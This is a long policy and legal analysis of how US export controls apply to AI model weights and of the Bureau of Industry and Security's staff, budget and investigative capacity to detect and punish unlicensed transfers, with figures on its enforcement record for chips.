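# Enforcing export controls on AI model weights: what the US Bureau of Industry and Security can detect and punish

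## When moving model weights counts as an export

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, computer chips and encryption programs. The State Department controls arms exports, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It decides which exports need a licence, grants or refuses licences, and investigates people who export without a required licence.

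Since October 2022, BIS has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to AI models by adding the weights of certain closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) to the control list under the code 4E091. BIS never enforced that entry and removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So the US control list no longer names model weights. Whether BIS could still catch and punish someone who sends them to the wrong place depends first on which ways of moving the file legally count as an export.

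### What a weights file is

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the next prediction less wrong, repeating this an enormous number of times. The arithmetic is not very secret, because published papers describe variants of the same few designs. The weights hold what the developer paid for, the result of months of computation on many thousands of chips.

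Model weights are stored as an ordinary file, or a few dozen of them. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. One with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can load it into suitable chips and run the model with free software, without the training data or the training budget. This is harder for closed models, whose developers do not publish their exact designs, and for the largest models, which need servers full of expensive chips. But much of the design can be worked out from the layout of the file (the names and sizes of its blocks of numbers), and running a model takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it.

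Copied model weights are harder for an enforcement agency to detect than missing chips. A missing crate of chips leaves a warehouse count short, but a developer whose weights someone has copied still has them, and the model runs as before. Nobody can recall a copy either, whereas a developer that only sells access through its own servers can close an account.

### Sending the file abroad

Part 734 of the EAR, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* reproduces as it stood in August 2026, defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". If a company in California has trained a model and keeps the weights private, an engineer who e-mails the file to a colleague in Germany is exporting it, and so is one who flies abroad with it on a laptop. The EAR disregard countries that the file only passes through, so they treat an e-mail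 sent to India through a server in the Netherlands as an export to India.

BIS also has jurisdiction over what the German colleague does next, because items of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Forwarding the file to Vietnam is a *reexport*, a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. Handing it to a different German firm is an *in-country transfer*, which BIS defines as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a firm that keeps the file and puts it to a new use also makes one. Jurisdiction is less clear if the German firm trains the model further. If the result counts as foreign technology mixed with American technology, the EAR apply only when controlled US content exceeds 10 or 25 per cent of its value, depending on the destination, with some exceptions. There is no agreed method for valuing the American share of a retrained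 model.

The e-mail to Germany is an export, but that alone does not make it unlawful. BIS treats whether an item is "subject to the EAR" as a separate question from whether a particular export of it needs a licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list fall into a residual class, EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a licence. Privately held American weights are now in that class unless an entry on the list describes them, so the e-mail would ordinarily need no licence.

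### Cloud storage and encryption

Suppose the company instead saves the weights to a cloud server in Ireland. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the EAR as treating a controlled file on a foreign cloud server like one in an e-mail, so an export has occurred and the user must ensure that it complies. But users often don't know where their provider stores the data. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, recommended contracts that limit storage to named countries, but warned that the legal duty stays with the user and that the government will still pursue the user if the provider breaks the contract.

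BIS eased this in 2016 with a provision on encryption. Under section 734.18, set out in BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing technology or software is no export, reexport or transfer if it meets four conditions:

- The material is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption, which means that it stays encrypted all the way from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
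- The encryption meets a US government standard (FIPS 140-2 or its successors), or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country of "Country Group D:5", the group under US arms embargoes, which includes China.

The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so a developer can store encrypted weights in Ireland for its own later use without this counting as an export. The provision's wording was the same in January 2025 and August 2026, and none of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists for the November 2026 rule affects it.

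The provision's limits matter more for weights than for most files. Ordinary "encrypted at rest" storage does not qualify, because a cloud provider that holds the decryption keys is a third party. The provision also covers only storage and transit. To run the model, a server has to decrypt the weights and load them into its chips, so a developer who runs it on a server in Ireland has sent usable weights there. Under section 734.19, a person who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the material without a required authorisation, needs the same authorisation as for sending the material itself.

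### A foreign employee in California

The file need not cross a border. If the developer lets an engineer on a work visa open the weights in its California office, the EAR may treat that as a *deemed export* to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose. Buchalter's *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes this as a risk that technology and AI employers often overlook because nothing leaves the country.

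Whether the deemed export rule covers weights depends on a classification that BIS has never fully settled. A deemed export is the release of "technology" or source code, "but not object code", which is the machine-readable form of a program. If weights are technology, whether opening them in California is an export depends on the engineer's nationality. If they are software in a form that only machines read, opening them there is not an export, although e-mailing them to Germany still is. In 2025 BIS treated weights as technology by controlling them under 4E091, where the letter E marks technology. With that entry gone, the general definition remains, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes from the statute as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some item. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is hard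 to name an item other than the model itself. This matters because information that falls outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR at all, unless it counts as software.

The definition of *release* also fits weights poorly. BIS lists two kinds of release: an inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, and an oral or written exchange of it. This wording suits blueprints and manuals. An engineer learns nothing from scrolling through the billions of decimals in a weights file, but can take the whole model by copying the file to a private drive without looking at it. BIS would presumably argue that passing on the file is an exchange. The definition also covers acts that cause a release "to yourself", so an employee who uses a borrowed password cannot argue that nobody gave the file away.

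### Use through an API

Most customers of a closed model never receive the weights. They send questions through an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the internet) to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answers. For about fifteen years, BIS's position on this kind of service rested on three advisory opinions, letters answering a company's question about how the EAR apply.

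BIS (2009) is the agency's first advisory opinion on cloud computing, issued that January to a company that rented out computing power. BIS reasoned that providing computing capacity is a service not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Sending the customer controlled software needed for the service, or unpublished manuals on how to use it, would be an export. The provider need not ask about its customers' nationality. It must still comply with section 744.6, which bars Americans from knowingly helping with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even through a service that the EAR do not otherwise cover. BIS treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge.

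The second opinion dates from 11 January 2011, and BIS lists it under the title *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*. BIS concluded that a cloud provider makes no deemed export when its foreign network administrators see controlled files stored by customers, because the provider is not the exporter of those files. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this gets the concept backwards, because a person who shows controlled technology to a foreign national is a deemed exporter without being an ordinary one. The objection seems right on the text of the EAR. BIS's answer also leaves the customer as the only party it could hold responsible, as López-Casero noted, although the customer may not know who the administrators are.

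The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers software that people use without installing it. The foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. BIS concluded that no software leaves the country, even when the user is a foreign government and the program contains restricted encryption. Chatbots work in almost exactly this way. BIS added that such a case may involve an export of technology, so an answer that contained controlled technical information could be an export even though the weights stayed on the US server.

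Developers can rely on these letters only to a limited extent. Each rests on the facts that one company described, and under the EAR nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the rules address the release of a file but are hard to apply to a model that replies to prompts in real time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from the three opinions when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. The November 2026 rule also narrowed the old position. BIS now requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The licence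 covers the chips, and a customer who only receives answers from a model still receives no weights.

The 2009 opinion also leaves a gap when a foreign company rents chips in a US data centre, trains its own model there and downloads the weights. The provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reads the opinion the same way for technology that a user creates on a provider's machines. But the customer is not the exporter either, because BIS's definition requires the exporter to be a person in the United States. Unless the provider acts as the customer's agent, the weights leave the country and nobody has the exporter's duties.

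### Posting the weights for everyone

If a developer posts weights on a public website for anyone to download, they are no longer subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 (eCFR, *Published*) excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and lists posting on a public internet site as one way to do so. If a Chinese military laboratory then downloads the file, BIS does not consider it an export of a controlled item. Open-weight models rely on this exclusion, which is why the 2025 rule covered only closed models.

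Under the condition about further dissemination, a developer that makes each downloader agree not to pass the file on has a weaker claim to the exclusion than one that attaches no such terms. Offering a download only to selected foreign customers does not qualify. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR prescribe precautions for internet downloads of encryption software, such as checking whether the requesting address belongs to a foreign government, but contain nothing comparable for weights.

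Section 734.7 does not specify who must do the posting. On a literal reading, weights that a thief or a careless partner uploads become "published" like any others, though BIS would surely contest that for the person who uploaded them. BIS can also keep a category of files subject to the EAR even when they are on the open internet, as it did in 2020 for digital files that let a machine tool or 3D printer make a gun. A weights file is likewise a set of numbers ready to load into a machine, so the gun-file rule is a precedent for a similar exception, but BIS has written none for AI.

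### What BIS can still control

Closed weights remain subject to the EAR if they count as technology or software, but a licence requirement has to come from something other than a control-list entry for weights, such as the destination or the recipient. Even EAR99 items need a licence for countries under a near-total embargo, such as Cuba. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and for most of them every item subject to the EAR needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. E-mailing closed weights to a listed Chinese company without a licence is therefore a violation today, with or without 4E091, though e-mailing them to an unlisted Chinese start-up may well not be.

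The end-use rules require a licence based on an item's purpose. Besides the weapons rule in section 744.6, BIS requires a licence for items bound for military-intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. These rules apply when the exporter knows of the forbidden use or BIS has given notice of it. BIS can give notice through an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce tells one company that particular exports now need a licence. According to Mayer Brown, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic cited the military-intelligence rule and a power in the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies. BIS can issue a letter quickly and without public consultation, but it binds only the addressee, so a rival with an equally capable model may continue exporting.

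Model weights might also fall under an existing technology entry. A model trained specifically to design a listed piece of equipment might count as technology for developing that equipment, and its weights would then need whatever licence the entry requires. The developer first decides whether an entry applies and may ask BIS for a ruling. Mayer Brown's lawyers also point to the 0Y521 series, a temporary holding category in which BIS could publish technical thresholds for models it considers a concern, and so restore a general rule in place of letters.

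### Penalties, and what BIS has to prove

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation to $374,474 by January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also revoke licences and bar the offender from exporting, which may hurt a company that depends on foreign sales more than the fine. The maximum criminal penalty is $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases.

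Civil liability is generally strict, so BIS need not show that the exporter meant to break the rules or even knew about them. A federal appeals court accepted that standard under the predecessor statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). A developer that shares a folder of weights with a company on the Entity List because someone mistyped an address has committed a violation. A criminal conviction requires that the person acted wilfully. In practice, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knew their conduct was unlawful. For a file transfer, they usually need messages or false paperwork to prove this, because the log shows only that the transfer happened.

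Removing 4E091 weakened civil enforcement, even though civil liability is described as strict. With 4E091 on the control list, BIS would have had to prove only what the file was and where it went. Under most of the end-use rules, it must also prove that the sender knew the purpose or had received notice. BIS can still use the simpler standard for violations of the Entity List and the embargoes.

The size of a fine is uncertain too. A fine of twice the value of the transaction can be calculated for a shipment of chips with an invoice, but weights that an employee e-mails to a friend have no price. BIS would have to choose between the fixed-sum penalty, which is trivial beside the cost of training a large model, and an estimate of the weights' value that the defendant's lawyers would dispute.

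## BIS's staff, budget and investigative powers

To punish someone for sending model weights abroad, BIS has to learn that the transfer happened and obtain a record of what the file was, who sent it and who received it. Its staff is small, and its methods developed around ports, warehouses and invoices.

Three parts of BIS share its budget. Export Enforcement has special agents, who investigate and can make arrests, and analysts, who look for suspicious buyers. Export Administration handles licence applications, and its engineers tell the agents whether an item needed a licence. A third office, set up in 2022, keeps risky foreign technology out of American networks and vehicles and has little to do with exports.

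### Staff and money since 2013

BIS had 171 enforcement positions in fiscal 2013 and 247 in fiscal 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. (A US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) The whole bureau grew from 403 positions to 585, but 104 of the 182 new positions went to the third office and only one went to Export Administration. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of licence applications Export Administration processed each year rose by about half, and the number of parties BIS added to the Entity List in a year rose from 185 to 465.

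GAO also found that BIS had no long-term estimate of how many people it needed. BIS last studied its whole workload in 2016, as the basis for a five-year budget plan, and its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after fiscal 2017. Officials could not say what had become of it because the employees who had worked on it no longer worked there. BIS wrote a newer assessment in March 2024, but when GAO asked for the supporting analysis, BIS did not provide the model behind its numbers. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

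BIS's requests have grown quickly all the same, and faster than what Congress has granted:

| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $94 million | 171 |
| 2024 | $191 million | 247 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 473 |
| 2026, granted | $235 million | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 669 |

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the latest enforcement figures in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July (Kessler, 2026). The enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials abroad and $122 million for fiscal 2026, and he asked for 669 positions, 65 officials abroad and $301 million for fiscal 2027. Of the 370 extra positions, 290 are for agents and 57 for people who generate leads and prosecute cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* by the trade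 law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The other 23 are for support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*.

The request would bring BIS as a whole to 1,077 positions. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* mistakenly reports this total as the number of people BIS would add.

Many of the 299 enforcement positions belong to analysts and support staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* counted about 150 criminal investigators in 2025. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), relaying an investigation by The Atlantic, reports fewer than 200 special agents in November 2026. Counts of the staff abroad vary more. The 2025 request listed 12 officers in ten cities and RedState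 gives about a dozen, while Kessler's figure is 25. He may be counting positions that BIS has funded but not filled, or staff other than the export control officers who visit foreign buyers.

The 2025 request gives an average of 23 cases for each field agent, though its opening summary gives 26, plus 19 leads. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) typically have 6 to 10. BIS wanted 193 more agents to bring its average down to that range. By its own figures, that would have been barely enough. About 150 investigators with 23 cases each have some 3,450 cases, which would be about ten each for 343 agents if the new agents opened no cases.

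### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave BIS much less than the $303 million requested. A House committee backed the full amount, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). A Senate committee offered $211 million, according to the same publication's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress enacted $235 million, according to the trade lawyer Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

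The House and Senate figures for 2027 are closer together. The House bill gives BIS all of the $450 million (House Appropriations Committee, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*), and the committee passed it by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). In a draft of 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put the figure at $414,189,000, which would cover about five-sixths of the increase that BIS wants.

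Neither bill is law. By late November the House had passed three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The government was operating under a stopgap law that kept spending at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office then asked for another stopgap to last until 31 March 2027. The exceptions Akin lists from that request include NASA's moon programme and submarine building, but not BIS. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may reopen the figures.

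Under stopgap funding, agencies generally cannot start new programmes and may slow their hiring, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding*. BIS will therefore probably have about its present staff until at least spring 2027. Agents hired after that will need training before they can run cases.

### Departures, engineers and computer systems

BIS has also been losing experienced staff. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites former officials who said up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including the bureau's leading specialists on AI, chips and diversion (the rerouting of goods to a forbidden buyer). That estimate may be high, because the officials spoke anonymously and were clearly unhappy with the new management. But CBS also checked an official registry of senior staff and found that the top career-level deputy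 posts for both export enforcement and export administration were vacant.

Fifty people would be less than a tenth of BIS's staff, but the agency relies heavily on a small number of technical specialists. The 2025 budget request counted only 33, who decide for about 150 investigators whether an item in a case needed a licence. Agents need that decision to get a search warrant, and prosecutors need the engineer who made it as a witness. CBS does not say how many of the 50 came from this group. The 2027 request includes 38 new positions for engineers and technical experts.

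In a chip case, the engineer compares the chip's specifications with the thresholds on the control list. In a case about model weights, the engineer may have to show that a file found on a suspect's drive is a copy of a particular company's model. This is fairly easy if investigators have both files, because even a copy that someone has trained further usually stays numerically close to the original. The engineer must also help to show why the file needed a licence, which is harder now that the control list has no entry for weights. BIS could hire people with the machine-learning skills to identify copied models, though it would have to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

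BIS's computer systems are a lesser problem for cases about weights. GAO found that BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified system, passes them to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State through a classified one, and keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website. Energy Department officials said they did not always know when such a report existed. BIS acknowledged that no single system held everything its partners needed, and asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to start modernising. Better systems would help officials connect a known buyer with an earlier suspicion, but none of the current systems holds data about file transfers.

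Some of the constraint may be political. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites sources who said that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips stalled in 2025 because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kessler and others interfered, and that investigators took cases to the FBI instead. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegation that he interfered "completely false". According to RedState, The Atlantic reported that Commerce had assigned BIS agents to guard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. The alleged interference, if true, matters much more than the guard duty, because four agents are only about 2 per cent of the force and adding agents would not restart a stalled case. Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced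 chips on 20 November 2026.

### Export filings, detentions and end-use checks

BIS's routine tools rely on comparing export filings with physical goods. An exporter who ships goods worth more than $2,500, or goods that need a licence, normally has to file electronically before they leave, naming the buyer, the final recipient, the item, its value and its classification. Analysts can search these filings for patterns, such as a new trading company in Malaysia that suddenly orders $50 million of servers. A false entry is itself an offence, so prosecutors can bring a charge even when the rest of the scheme is hard to prove.

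The Census Bureau's Foreign Trade Regulations, which govern export filings, exclude "electronic transmissions and intangible transfers" (15 CFR 30.2), so a company that sends model weights abroad electronically does not have to make an export filing, whether or not the transfer needs a licence. If BIS licensed a company to send weights to a customer abroad, it would know what the application described, but no filing would show when the company sent the file or whether it sent a different one. BIS could require reports as a condition of the licence. It has no routine source of information on transfers that need no licence. The same regulations also exempt most software and technology that needs no licence when it is shipped on a physical drive.

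If an export filing for goods looks wrong, BIS or customs officers can hold the shipment at the port while someone checks the buyer, and seize it if the export is illegal. They detained 705 shipments in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Model weights sent over the internet don't pass through a port. A 140-gigabyte model takes about twenty minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection, and only the developer's own security software can stop it. Officers have a chance to intercept weights if someone carries them out on a laptop or drive. Customs officers can search departing travellers' devices, and GAO notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provided for BIS to conduct border searches. But thousands of laptops leave the country every hour, so officers need to know whose to search.

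After goods arrive, BIS can conduct an end-use check, in which an official visits the foreign buyer. Officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of these checks in fiscal 2025. An official checking a server can compare its serial number with the invoice and see whether it is in the rack. A missing server is strong evidence of diversion, and the buyer has to explain its absence.

A check on weights could establish that the recipient exists and has computers able to run the model, but not that it has kept the file to itself, because a company that has passed on a copy still has its own. An officer could ask for the server's access logs, but the company under suspicion controls those logs and can edit them. BIS also chooses which recipients of goods to visit largely from filings and licences, and an unlicensed file transfer produces neither.

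### Subpoenas, warrants and cloud providers

BIS has stronger tools once it suspects someone. Under the 2018 Act it can subpoena documents and testimony, and its agents can carry out search warrants. When the export is a physical shipment, investigators can subpoena purchase orders, freight bills and bank records from several companies with different interests, and they can often use one company's records to expose another's lies. A file transfer may involve only a sender and a recipient. But if an employee copied the weights and the developer is innocent, the developer's systems may have logged who opened which file, from which device and when.

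Those logs exist only if somebody decided to keep them. Amazon's cloud storage, for example, records downloads of individual files only if the customer has turned that logging on. The EAR require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years, but the documents the regulations list are mostly contracts, correspondence and accounts. A company that logged a particular export probably has to keep that log, but the rules do not require it to create one.

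When the records sit with a cloud provider, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what investigators can get. They usually proceed in steps:

1. They send the provider a letter telling it to preserve the account's data for 90 days, which they can renew once. This needs no judge, and it matters because providers delete logs on a schedule.
2. With a subpoena, they can get the customer's name and payment details, the times of its sessions and the network addresses it connected from.
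3. For other records about the account, such as logs of which files moved and when, they need a court order. The court must see specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
4. For the contents, which here means the weights and any messages, they get a search warrant, and have to show probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime.

The third and fourth steps are part of criminal law. An official building only a civil case can use BIS's subpoena to get basic account details, but will generally get the file logs from the customer rather than from the provider. A developer that wants to help can easily export its own logs or consent to the provider handing them over. The foreign company in the case described earlier, which rents American chips, trains a model and takes the weights home, has no reason to consent. Investigators would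 need probable cause for a crime to get a warrant, and it is unclear whether anyone in that arrangement has broken a rule.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within US jurisdiction must produce data that it controls, even if the server is in Ireland. But if the recipient stores the weights with a Chinese company that has no business in the United States, US investigators have to ask the Chinese government, which has little reason to help. If the customer encrypted the weights and kept the key, the provider can hand over only the encrypted file. The customer's logs would still show that something of the right size moved at a certain time, which is useful evidence but does not prove what the file was.

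Search warrants for homes and offices fill part of this gap. Forensic examiners can copy a suspect's laptop and often find traces of connected drives, typed commands and deleted files. Messages on the laptop are just as important because they are the usual evidence that the suspect acted wilfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists computer forensics among its methods for detecting intangible transfers, along with identifying foreign entities in the United States and examining foreign investments. Forensics works only once investigators have the device, and the other two methods start from people and companies rather than data traffic, so none of them would alert BIS to a transfer by someone it had no reason to watch.

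### Undercover agents, informants and companies that report themselves

GAO lists undercover operations among the powers the 2018 Act provided for. An agent can pose as a supplier of restricted chips, let a buyer explain how he plans to disguise the shipment, and deliver a dummy crate. This works nearly as well for model weights. An agent posing as a foreign buyer could ask an AI company employee for the weights and record the reply, which would be good evidence of intent. But the agent first needs a tip from someone else that the employee is open to offers.

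Informants can supply that tip, and they may be the most useful source for weights because a colleague can see things that no system recorded. For example, a colleague might notice that an engineer has been copying model files before leaving for a foreign competitor. Many more people can notice an illegal chip shipment, including warehouse staff, drivers and rival dealers. The weights of a closed model may be accessible to only a few dozen people, most of whom could lose well-paid jobs by reporting a colleague.

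BIS may already pay informers. The Senate's draft spending bill for 2027, like earlier spending laws, includes "awards of compensation to informers" among the permitted uses of BIS's budget, but it sets no rate and does not guarantee payment. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a reward programme at BIS like that of the Securities and Exchange Commission and give informers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines.

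A reward of this kind suits chip smuggling better than transfers of weights. If BIS fines a chip smuggler $100 million, the informant could receive tens of millions. If it could impose only the fixed maximum of $374,474 for one unlicensed transfer of weights, the informant would get at most about $112,000, probably less than a year's pay for an engineer at a leading AI company. The reward could be much higher if BIS counted many violations or persuaded a court that the weights were worth billions. A flat minimum award would avoid that uncertainty, but BIS would have to pay it from its own budget.

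Companies also report themselves. BIS's guidelines normally cut the penalty for a voluntary self-disclosure, and since 2024 they have treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A company may discover a wrongly shipped machine when the invoice does not match the licence, or a wrong download when it checks users' internet addresses against a list of countries. The German software company SAP's disclosure about Iran drew on address records of this kind. For weights, disclosure is the most likely way for BIS to learn of a mistake. It is much less likely to reveal deliberate transfers, because the people responsible won't report themselves and the company may not have noticed.

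Disclosure also depends on trust between BIS and industry, which may be weakening. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that Commerce is stressing enforcement and engaging less with companies. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen. Higher fines may push some companies to disclose violations early to get a reduced penalty. But less outreach would most hurt the companies BIS knows least about. An AI start-up with no export lawyers, whose staff have never met a BIS agent, may not realise that sharing a folder can count as an export.

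### Intelligence and the joint strike force

Intelligence agencies and other investigators pass leads to BIS. For chips, a lead might be an intercepted order or a bank's report of odd payments, and BIS can then look for matching filings. Large shipments need large payments, so the money often leaves a trail even when the goods are mislabelled. Someone who sends weights to a friend may receive nothing, or only a job offer later, so there may be no payment to trace. Intelligence agencies may still discover that a Chinese laboratory has an American company's model, and this may be the only way to learn of a theft that the company missed. Prosecutors often cannot use such a discovery in court without exposing its source, so investigators have to prove the transfer separately with ordinary records.

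BIS's agents rarely work alone on serious cases. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which teams prosecutors with agents from BIS, the FBI and HSI around the country. BIS told GAO that the strike force was meant to counter attempts by hostile states to acquire sensitive technology. It gives BIS access to grand juries, the FBI's computer specialists and more agents. BIS also has a field office in San Jose, near many of the leading AI developers, and in 2025 it had agents working inside 14 FBI field offices, including Seattle's.

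Two of the first five cases the strike force announced, in May 2023, concerned engineers accused of taking source code from American employers. Prosecutors charged both with theft of trade secrets. To prove that charge, they must show that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that the thief meant to benefit someone else, but not that the code needed an export licence. So the government can sometimes punish an employee who steals weights without relying on export rules. The charge does not cover a developer that sends its own weights to the wrong customer, and in that case BIS is the only agency with an obvious claim to jurisdiction.

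### Whether more agents would find more transfers

Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was exaggerating, since his own request would make it 2.2 times larger, but his claim that the unit needs more agents is well supported for controls on goods. Agents have more cases and leads than they can pursue, and each lead points to records that somebody could collect. BIS counted 19 leads for every agent in 2025, so more agents should produce more cases, at least if their superiors let them finish their investigations.

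Lutnick also told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. The 2025 request says that penalties since 2012 have averaged more than $3.3 million a year per agent. But it also cites $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. In the last fiscal year it covers, civil penalties and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or less than $80,000 per investigator. By Kessler's figures, penalties then rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while Congress held BIS's budget at the 2024 level. The increase came from a few very large cases and had little to do with the number of agents.

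The objection to applying Kessler's argument to weights is that more agents do not create missing records. They can't recover a download log that the developer never kept, and more analysts don't help if no filing shows that the file left the country. This seems right for the first stage of a case, when somebody has to notice the transfer. It is less convincing for the later stages, because interviewing witnesses, examining laptops and applying for warrants all take time, and an agent with 23 other cases may put them off until the provider has deleted its logs. More officers abroad could also find informants inside foreign companies who may know about a copy that left no record in the United States.

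However, BIS would probably need few agents for this work. Only a handful of American companies train the most capable closed models, and most of them work in a few cities. Ten agents and a few machine-learning engineers could know every one of those companies' security teams by name, which would be impossible with the many thousands of firms that export chips and machines. The group would be more effective if the companies also had to log access to their weights and report suspected copying within days. BIS could attach those duties to licences, but most exports of closed weights now need no licence, so it would have to write a separate rule and be able to check that companies were following it.

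## Enforcement on physical goods: chipmaking equipment and AI chips

Nearly all BIS enforcement so far has involved physical goods, so its record on them is the best guide to what its agents can do when there is a shipment to follow. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officials detained 705 shipments and seized 232, and BIS sent 455 warning letters. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 54 of them before the goods left and the rest after they arrived.

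### What the totals count

Few of the 53 administrative actions came from a new investigation of a company. In 29 of them, BIS barred someone from exporting because a court had already convicted that person, usually of smuggling guns or ammunition. In another 13, it issued, renewed or amended temporary export bans, ten of which applied to Russian airlines. One wireless company accepted a suspended ban, and the other ten companies agreed to pay a fine.

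Fines varied widely as a share of the goods' value. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a licence. That is about 3 per cent of the wafers' value, while the law allowed up to 200 per cent. BIS has wide discretion to settle for less than the maximum.

The convictions mostly concern guns and Russia. BIS, which licenses exports of most civilian firearms, lists 63 of the 65 convictions (a court sealed the other two). Of those 63, 28 concern guns, gun parts or ammunition. Only two of the 63 concern chipmaking, and none concerns AI chips. In the two chipmaking cases, Lin Chen got four months in prison and a $5,000 fine for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

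BIS reports how many end-use checks it made, but not how many found a problem or how many involved chips. Officers posted abroad made about 1,620 of the checks. If there were twelve such officers, the number in BIS's 2025 budget request, each made about 135 checks in the year. An officer with that workload can count the servers in a warehouse but will rarely have time to find out who uses them.

### How two cases produced most of the 2025 penalties

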